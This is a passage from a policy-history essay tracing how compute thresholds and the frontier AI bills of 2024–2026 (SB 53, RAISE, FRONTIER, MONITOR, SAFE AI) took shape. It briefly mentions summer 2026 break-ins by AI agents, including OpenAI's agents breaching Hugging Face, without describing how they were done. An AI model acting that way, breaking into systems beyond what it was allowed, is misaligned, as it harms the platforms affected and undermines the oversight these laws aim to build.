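| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs, with separate rules for fine-tuned versions | Vetoed September 2024 |
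| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also require over $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act, as passed June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs, or a model distilled from one of these for over $5 million | Amended to follow SB 53 closely |

### Where else the idea could have come from

American officials set export limits based on computing power long before anyone worked on AI governance. In the early 1990s they restricted exports of computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, and they raised the limit repeatedly as ordinary machines got faster. In October 2022 the Commerce Department applied similar limits to the advanced chips that China could buy.

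These rules limit operations per second, whereas a training threshold limits total operations. Biden's order used both, since it also required reports on any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. The clause's drafters were evidently comfortable describing computers by their speed, as export lawyers do.

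But export controls are not a fully separate origin, because ideas and people were moving both ways between research and government. Saif Khan, who wrote about AI chips at the same Georgetown research centre as Buchanan, later worked on technology policy at the National Security Council. Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, later co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

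The AI companies have an equally good claim. OpenAI published the 2018 measurements. On 16 May 2023, seven weeks before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence. He wasn't sure it was the best way, and he expected the threshold to move as algorithms became more efficient. Six days later OpenAI proposed an international authority for AI projects above some level of capability or resources such as compute.

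Companies had little to lose from a high threshold. In October 2023 no publicly known model had been trained with 10^26 operations, so Biden's threshold applied to nothing already on sale. This makes it easier to believe that the companies' support mattered, but it doesn't show that they suggested the figure.

OpenAI also employed governance researchers by then. Jade Leung had moved there from GovAI, and she and Brundage both co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. There is no public evidence that they influenced what Altman told the Senate, but if they did, the company's proposal is partly a success for Dafoe's field-building model.

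Any of these groups would find it hard to defend a claim that it invented compute thresholds. Governments that wanted to regulate only the biggest models would probably have found some measure of size without help from governance researchers, because export officials and AI companies were already counting operations. The researchers more plausibly contributed by collecting the data, explaining why compute was a usable measure and supplying some of the people who worked on the rules.

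### The argument over quality

By mid-2024, both the executive order and the AI Act were in place, and researchers were publishing their most careful work on whether the thresholds made sense.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities, and so with its potential for harm. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. Other measures do worse on at least one of these points. For example, a test of dangerous abilities is closer to what regulators care about, but nobody can run it on a model that doesn't exist yet.

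Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and don't think it should decide which safety measures a developer must take. They think a model that crosses the compute threshold should get a closer look, and that the results should determine what happens next. They approve of the American order and the EU Act because both used compute mainly as a filter.

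Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that governments had not justified the numbers they chose. Better data, fine-tuning and longer reasoning can all make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute. She thought the existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

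One of her points was that small models increasingly beat much larger ones on a public leaderboard. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. BLOOM, a large model from 2022, had 176 billion parameters and about 366 billion training tokens, which works out to roughly 3.9 × 10^23 operations. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.2 × 10^23 operations, nearly twice as many as BLOOM.

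Her broader point about efficiency holds up much better. In 2024 researchers from Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would have halved nearly five times in the 38 months from Biden's order to December 2026. Matching a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations would now take only about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. At the slow end of their range, 14 months per halving, it would take about 1.5 × 10^25.

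Heim and Koessler expected governments to update the numbers for this reason, and they discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms. Hooker suggested thresholds that change as the field advances, for instance by covering some top share of models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. The two papers agree on quite a lot and differ mostly over whether a crude filter is worth having in the meantime.

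That depends on what duties the filter triggers. Wrongly including a model does little harm if the only duty is a short notice, as Casper and colleagues argued about registration, whereas leaving out a dangerous one could do a lot. This favors a low threshold for light duties, but the American thresholds did the opposite, setting a high number for duties that were mostly paperwork. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions a worry that thresholds create a regulatory cliff, since a company just below one has a reason to stay there.

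### What Anthropic's figures mean for coverage

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Hooker's side its best evidence so far. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. The discussion in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the page as adding that many used "considerably less", and reports a clarification from Anthropic that the figures include reinforcement learning.

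That clarification matters for SB 53, which counts reinforcement learning too. Without it, some of these models might have crossed California's threshold after all.

Lawmakers had some warning. In March 2025, six months before Newsom signed SB 53, Willison (2025) quoted a writer who had heard from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, so it was reasonable to expect that the threshold would come to cover them. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) still reported that only a few models exceeded it, according to outside estimates.

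Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. One commenter in the backslashN discussion guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models are above this threshold. If so, Anthropic is covered as a company, but most of the duties apply only to the models that cross the threshold. A Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be exempt from those duties, however capable it was.

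The revenue test spares small companies, but it does not close this gap by bringing in efficient models, because a company must meet both tests. A developer with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model used 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties as a frontier developer. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model that used 2 × 10^26 operations would have some duties, but according to a September 2025 analysis from the California State Assembly, it would only have to publish a high-level transparency report.

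The other laws would treat the same models differently:

- Biden's order would have required no reports on most of the 2026 Claude models, unless the Commerce Department had lowered the number.
- SB 1047 would also have missed them under its main test. It might have caught some as fine-tuned versions of a larger model.
- The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 might have caught a model distilled from a larger one, meaning that it learned from the larger model's outputs. The commenter speculates that one recent Claude model was made partly in this way.
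- The EU Act covers any that used more than 10^25 operations. Kaplan's statement doesn't reveal how many did, because "under 10^26" includes models on both sides of the European threshold.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point and that since June the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that some of them fall between the two thresholds. He thought it might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

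A threshold of 10^25 would make California's coverage similar to Europe's, and the revenue test would then be useful for keeping small companies out. McCandlish said that because the rules relied on 10^26 alone, they did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that Europe's rules might not cover the model involved either, although their threshold is ten times lower.

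Some researchers would rather regulate companies than models. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research or compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a similar Michigan bill with two spending thresholds, $100 million over the previous year and $5 million for one model. By Anthropic's account of its cost, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have far exceeded the second threshold. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting all the compute a company uses to improve AI capabilities, including experiments that make training more efficient. Somebody would still have to decide which experiments count.

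SB 53 does at least require the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler claim both as advantages of compute, though the bill's drafters might have thought of them independently.

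The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures, and its recommendations don't change the law until the legislature acts. The figures also show how little outsiders could verify. Reuel, Soder and colleagues reported in 2024 that there was no way to check whether a company had crossed the EU's threshold, and Anthropic corrected the public estimates in 2026 only because it chose to.

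### What this does to the critics' claims

The history of compute thresholds refutes the strongest version of the complaint about abstraction, because research that few if any officials had asked for turned out to be usable. In 2018, counting the operations in old training runs looked like an academic exercise. Five years later, when a government needed to distinguish frontier models from ordinary ones, the unit of measurement, the data and several people who understood both were already available.

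The history of compute thresholds supports a narrower complaint, that the idea reached law before researchers had done much public work on where to set the threshold, when to change it and how to check it. The two main papers on those questions came out after the executive order and the EU agreement. California then kept the threshold from Biden's order for another two years, through one veto and an expert report, while training became far more efficient. Researchers had explained the problem by then, so most of the blame for keeping the old number belongs to the legislature, or to the lack of anyone who took responsibility for updating it.

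Green-Lowe's scale fits this case poorly. It places arguments about where to set a compute threshold three steps from government action, but that was the research American lawmakers most needed in 2025. They had a finished clause, organised advocates and a willing governor, and they copied a threshold that most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below. Green-Lowe's advice to take the work to someone who can act on it fits much better, because Hooker's paper had been public for more than a year when Newsom signed SB 53.

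Thresholds are also a favourable case for the defenders, because people remember them for their success. The windfall clause and compulsory insurance came from the same field, and Green-Lowe still listed both as orphaned policies in 2025. Compute thresholds had unusual advantages over them. A threshold was a single number that export officials already understood, companies were willing to accept it, and at first it cost them almost nothing.

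## Frontier AI laws and the congressional bills of 2026

A compute threshold determines only which companies or models a law covers. Legislators also have to write those companies' duties. In 2026 members of Congress drafted such duties in more detail than before, so it is possible to check what research they had and whether research was what they lacked.

### What the states had already enacted

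Federal drafters had state laws to copy. California's SB 53 requires developers that meet its revenue test to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how they protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours to notify an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't require an outside audit or permission to release a model.

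The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further and would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban, kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws require companies to explain their decisions to release models but leave those decisions to the companies, so in Casper and colleagues' terms they are almost entirely process regulation.

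### From Mythos to the FRONTIER Act

A federal version of these laws still looked unlikely in March 2026, when the White House was telling Congress not to create new federal rulemaking for AI (IAPP, *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months. Trump soon signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

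A few days later, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft was 269 pages long and had four more backers, two from each party. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit them. It would also have given a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that replaced the AI Safety Institute.

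The drafters could hardly have written all this from scratch in the two months after Mythos, and they drew on earlier bills and state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies text from several existing bipartisan bills, including one whose sponsors had tried for years to put CAISI into law. The sponsors' *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) says the draft would raise leading state laws on transparency, audits and whistleblowers to national standards. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office gives the same $500 million revenue threshold and the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines as California's SB 53.

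The federal draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, while, according to IAPP, state laws cap total fines at between $1 million and $3 million. Under the draft, a company that ignored its own framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

The draft also contained a preemption clause, under which federal law would have displaced state law on the same matter. The clause would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that civil society groups, AI safety advocates, labour groups and Democrats in Congress attacked this clause, while Republicans complained that the regulation could undermine innovation. Bullock, a co-author of *Radical Optionality*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless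 Congress fixed the preemption clause.

On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, the same six members introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. The introduction prompted *Congress moves at tech pace*, a follow-up to a post from two days earlier in which the same writer had praised the draft as "the best AI bill that Congress hasn't introduced yet".

As the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains, the bill sorted developers into tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

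| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending, over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
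| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether the company controls catastrophic risk well enough |

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then have suspended the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one, renewable only with a fresh finding. Developers could have demanded a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. Violating the order would have cost up to $10 million a day.

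This is much stronger than anything in SB 53, but the bill kept the 10^26 threshold as the entry condition. The summary describes a power for the regulator to raise the thresholds by rule, but none to lower them. A regulator who could only raise them could not have responded to the efficiency gains that Hooker, and Heim and Koessler, had pointed out two years earlier.

### One window or two

By September, OpenAI was urging Congress to act before it adjourned. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the policy window was open "for now". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and accepted that the first ones would be imperfect. He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. He attributed the change to the recent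 jump in model capabilities.

Lehane had OpenAI's interests to look after. He wanted the requirements to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and he warned against rules that would restrict open models or entrench incumbents. Still, OpenAI could endorse the bills that week only because other people had written them before the company was interested.

For a few days, his optimism looked reasonable. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. On 14 September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, but *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz 2026) reported that the president disagreed. The next day, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a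 vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026).

A week after Lehane's statement, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the window before the midterm elections was essentially shut. Senator John Kennedy was about to seek unanimous consent for a "kill switch" that companies themselves would control, because he thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the session after them. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. AI executives signed a voluntary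 accord with Trump that day.

OpenAI and Semafor, which published Everett and Gold's reports, could both be right. Herweg and colleagues' distinction between getting a proposal onto the agenda and getting it adopted fits September 2026 well. A frightening model, the summer's break-ins by AI agents and a public resignation from Anthropic had put frontier AI on the agenda. Adoption needed floor time, votes from both parties and a president receptive to the warnings, which Trump had called a "hoax" that month. The missing votes are hard to blame on researchers, since the senators who objected to fast-tracking did not lack a section-by-section summary.

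The attention outlasted the election, which one would not expect from Kingdon's account. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that there were many Democratic proposals, from Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for "constant oversight" to a ban on superintelligence. They expected none to pass that year. Anthropic had circulated its own bill, which leaked. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and feared that it could prevent stronger regulation later. An AI company can evidently give lawmakers finished text while a policy window is open, as Meta did in Europe in 2023.

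Democrats won control of Congress in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that were out by 4 December. Trahan had revised FRONTIER, without Obernolte's name on it. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican backer.

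All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how a model gets to market:

- **FRONTIER**, as revised, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers.
- **MONITOR** also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
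- **SAFE AI** would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use, against standards the government sets. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

None of these bills is law, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced in the next. Most of SAFE AI would take effect only 18 months after passage, but the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would apply almost immediately. The executive branch is moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval rule as roughly what the administration already does, and report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A president can withdraw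 such demands as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Where the provisions came from

Research on several of these duties began long before the window opened. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), by Matthew Scherer, suggested that an agency certify AI systems and that developers who skipped certification face strict liability. *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), by the lawyer Andrew Tutt, proposed a federal agency that would keep certain algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. Both papers predate Dafoe's agenda and neither was about frontier models, so they belong more to the history of AI law than to the field the critics have in mind.

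A closer precedent for the verifiers is *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), in which Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI companies and answer to the government for results. The 2020 report in which Brundage and his co-authors asked a lab to measure its computing power also recommended work on third-party auditing and more sharing of information about AI incidents.

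Supporters of FRONTIER sound much like Clark and Hadfield. In a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" because technology moves faster than any law. California's SB 813, introduced in early 2025 and one of the bills OpenAI endorsed, would designate organisations of this kind. The idea could plausibly have moved from Clark and Hadfield's paper to a state bill and then to a federal one over about seven years. The resemblance alone doesn't prove this, since any lawyer would have arrived at much the same arrangement from the example of financial auditing.

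Companies adopted safety frameworks before they were written into law. In September 2023 the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, described "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer says in advance which dangerous abilities would require it to add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published one that month, and competitors followed with their own. California's SB 53 then required the largest developers to do something many of them already did, which must have made the bill easier to pass. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on such frameworks, even among governments that otherwise lost interest in AI safety. On Green-Lowe's scale, METR's idea was a new proposal three levels from government action, and it spread because companies adopted it before any advocate had to get it through a legislature.

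Limits on the pace of capabilities had much less prior work to draw on. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed an international cap on training compute in November 2023, after earlier calls for a pause. But a compute cap does not limit how fast capabilities grow, and Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the first bill to address pacing directly.

The table gives early proposals, not necessarily the first ever made:

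| Provision | Early research proposal | Legal text before 2026 | Who carried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | METR, 2023 | Yes, enacted in SB 53 and RAISE | AI companies, then Wiener; Obernolte and Trahan federally |
| Outside audits | Clark and Hadfield, 2019; Brundage and co-authors, 2020 | Yes, including SB 813 and CAIP's model bill | CAIP and Fathom; Obernolte and Trahan |
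| Incident reporting | Brundage and co-authors, 2020 | Yes, enacted in SB 53 and RAISE | Wiener; Obernolte and Trahan |
| Release approval | Tutt, 2017 | Yes, in CAIP's model bill | CAIP; Schiff |
| Evaluators inside companies | No clear AI source; nuclear regulators already post inspectors at power plants | Unclear for AI | Schiff, for independent monitors; Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, for government ones |
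| Developer liability | Scherer, 2016 | Yes, in a 2025 Senate bill on AI product liability | Senators Durbin and Hawley; Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Limits on the pace of capabilities | Miotti and Wasil, 2023, for a compute cap | No earlier bill, according to Hashim and colleagues | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |

Legal text for most of these duties existed before Mythos, which supports the defenders' claim about having ideas ready in advance. It also supports Segerie, because most of that text had made no progress in Congress until events frightened people. It does not support the complaint that no usable proposals existed, at least in 2026, though that complaint was much fairer about 2022.

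Embedded evaluators and pacing, two of the most far-reaching provisions in SAFE AI, also have the least prior drafting to draw on. Somebody will have to define a limit on "the rate of growth in capabilities" precisely enough for a company to know when it has broken the law. Westover and Sheffield had difficulty deciding which experiments count as capabilities work, and the regulator would face a similar problem. Officials do have a question for researchers here, and the proposal is likely to receive a bill number.

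In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in November, Beyer said the lawmakers were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff says he spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had heard about the threat to humankind for years. He adds that he isn't sure everyone in Congress had done the same. His account suggests a slower kind of influence, close to what Weiss meant by enlightenment, although a senator introducing a bill has good reason to present himself as well informed.

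### The orphans and the office in Commerce

The federal bills of 2026 take up some of the policies that Green-Lowe listed as orphaned. They centre on industry standards and checks on whether companies follow them. SAFE AI covers liability, though Hashim and colleagues don't say whether a victim would have to prove carelessness, which was Green-Lowe's main concern. Verifiers would get access to companies' models and records, but companies would hire these verifiers, and Green-Lowe wanted access for outside safety researchers.

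Two of Green-Lowe's other ideas loosely resembled provisions in the June draft. He wanted antitrust protection for companies that discuss safety standards with each other, the kind of talks Lehane says OpenAI will now hold with its competitors. The draft would have extended until 2035 a law that gives similar protection to companies that share cybersecurity information. Green-Lowe also asked for grants for research on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, and the draft offered prizes instead.

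Neither summary from Trahan's office includes the remaining six: the windfall clause, visas, compulsory insurance, the hotline, chip monitoring, and autonomous weapons. Some of these would be out of place in a bill about frontier developers, though insurance would fit.

CAIP's own bill did better than the orphaned proposals. Like CAIP's bill, MONITOR combines private assessment with government control over releases. CAIP also anticipated the later bills when it concluded that Commerce would need a regulatory office separate from NIST. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had CAISI both write voluntary guidelines and license verifiers. Seven weeks later, they had moved licensing and rulemaking to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. By December, all three proposals included a new regulator in the department.

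No public evidence shows that they got this from CAIP, which had closed a year earlier. They could have learned it from Romney's bill, which he introduced on 19 December 2024 with two Democrats, another Republican and an independent (U.S. Congress, 2024), or by asking NIST. The answer was also not obvious to everyone. After Green-Lowe complained that there was no such bill, Hawley and Blumenthal had turned their framework into the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). According to the security company ObjectSecurity, it would have put the evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and barred developers from deploying covered systems unless they complied.

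The convergence supports Green-Lowe's view that drafting teaches people things they cannot learn from reading. It fits less well with his view that groups like CAIP had to survive for the lesson to reach Congress. He could more fairly complain that other people may have had to relearn it.

### What was still unsettled

When Obernolte and Trahan began drafting, there was no agreement on preemption, what the regulator could realistically do, or who should assess the models. Research could have helped much more with some of these questions than with others.

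The dispute over preemption was mostly political, since careful legal text was already available. By October 2025, Ball had written a draft statute that displaced state rules on how developers build and release models but preserved state power over AI use and over general laws such as contract and consumer protection. The June draft divided federal and state authority in nearly the same way. FRONTIER then narrowed the preemption clause to catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, though the summary of it mentions no three-year limit. Neither version satisfied opponents. Hashim and Irwin found that many Democrats considered FRONTIER a nonstarter because of preemption, while the technology analyst Adam Thierer said there could be no national framework without preemption.

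Some of the disagreement over preemption was about facts. Its defenders worry about companies facing a patchwork of different rules, but IAPP found the federal draft remarkably similar in scope to all three state frameworks, so the rules on frontier safety were fairly uniform. A study measuring the extra cost of complying with three such laws might have weakened the patchwork argument, but it would not have settled whether California should be free to pass something stricter in 2028. Advocates treated that question as a matter of power. In a letter, the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, and demanded mandatory standards set by government and compulsory independent audits. By December no major proposal preempted stronger state laws, a change that owed more to public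 alarm and midterm politics than to any new finding about federalism.

Research on agency capacity was available on some questions and missing on others. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money separately. If CAISI had done nothing but assess the roughly five frontier laboratories, it would have had about $20 million a year for each, but it would also have had to write standards, track AI progress and license verifiers. There is little public evidence on what a thorough assessment of a frontier model costs, so it is hard to say whether the sum was generous or far too small.

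In a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a ban on releasing models until CAISI has tested them is effective only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Developing better testing methods is a research problem, which Reuel and colleagues described in 2024, but hiring is not. Government salaries were widely known to put off AI experts, and the draft sensibly let CAISI pay more than the normal scale. FRONTIER's timetable was less realistic, because it gave an Under Secretary, whose office did not yet exist, 180 days to finish three sets of rules.

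Available research seems to have gone unused on the question of who should assess the models. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, and SAFE AI relies on government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch. Fathom argues that only a competitive market will keep up with the technology. Nobody has compared the two approaches for frontier AI, so neither side can show that it is right.

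But there is good evidence on how to arrange private audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. Under FRONTIER, each very large developer would have hired its own verifier. The drafters saw the danger, because they asked Congress's auditors to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry, but a yearly report is a weak substitute for changing who pays. The June draft had also made verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited, which removed another reason to be strict.

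Verifiers would also have needed a standard to assess models against. FRONTIER's standard was mitigation good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, because nobody can estimate either the benefits or the risk with any precision. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had advised in 2024 that developers should rely mainly on thresholds for dangerous capabilities until estimates of risk improved. A drafter who had read their paper might have written the definition differently. It is unclear whether any drafter had, but a ten-minute conversation would have been enough to explain the advice.

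In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, published in October, the lawyer Zoë Baird (2026) concluded that Congress was unprepared. She argued that when engineers and executives warn about their own products, the debate over whether government should act ought to be over. She wanted a bipartisan commission of public officials and private experts to help decide the government's role, and cited as precedents the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. She thought Congress should require embedded independent reviewers right away, without waiting for the commission.

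Her diagnosis fits most members of Congress better than it fits those who were drafting legislation. Obernolte had co-chaired a House task force on AI that published its findings in December 2024, and part of the June draft follows its recommendations. A commission would also take time. The September 11 commission reported about 20 months after its creation, and one that started in January 2027 and took as long would report in September 2028. Newsom's working group took only nine months, and its report helped him and Wiener agree on SB 53. A similarly quick federal commission might help the two camps agree on the roles of private and government assessors, since both want some kind of testing and there is evidence to gather. On preemption, it would probably have to propose a compromise, which members of Congress can reach without a commission once they have the votes.
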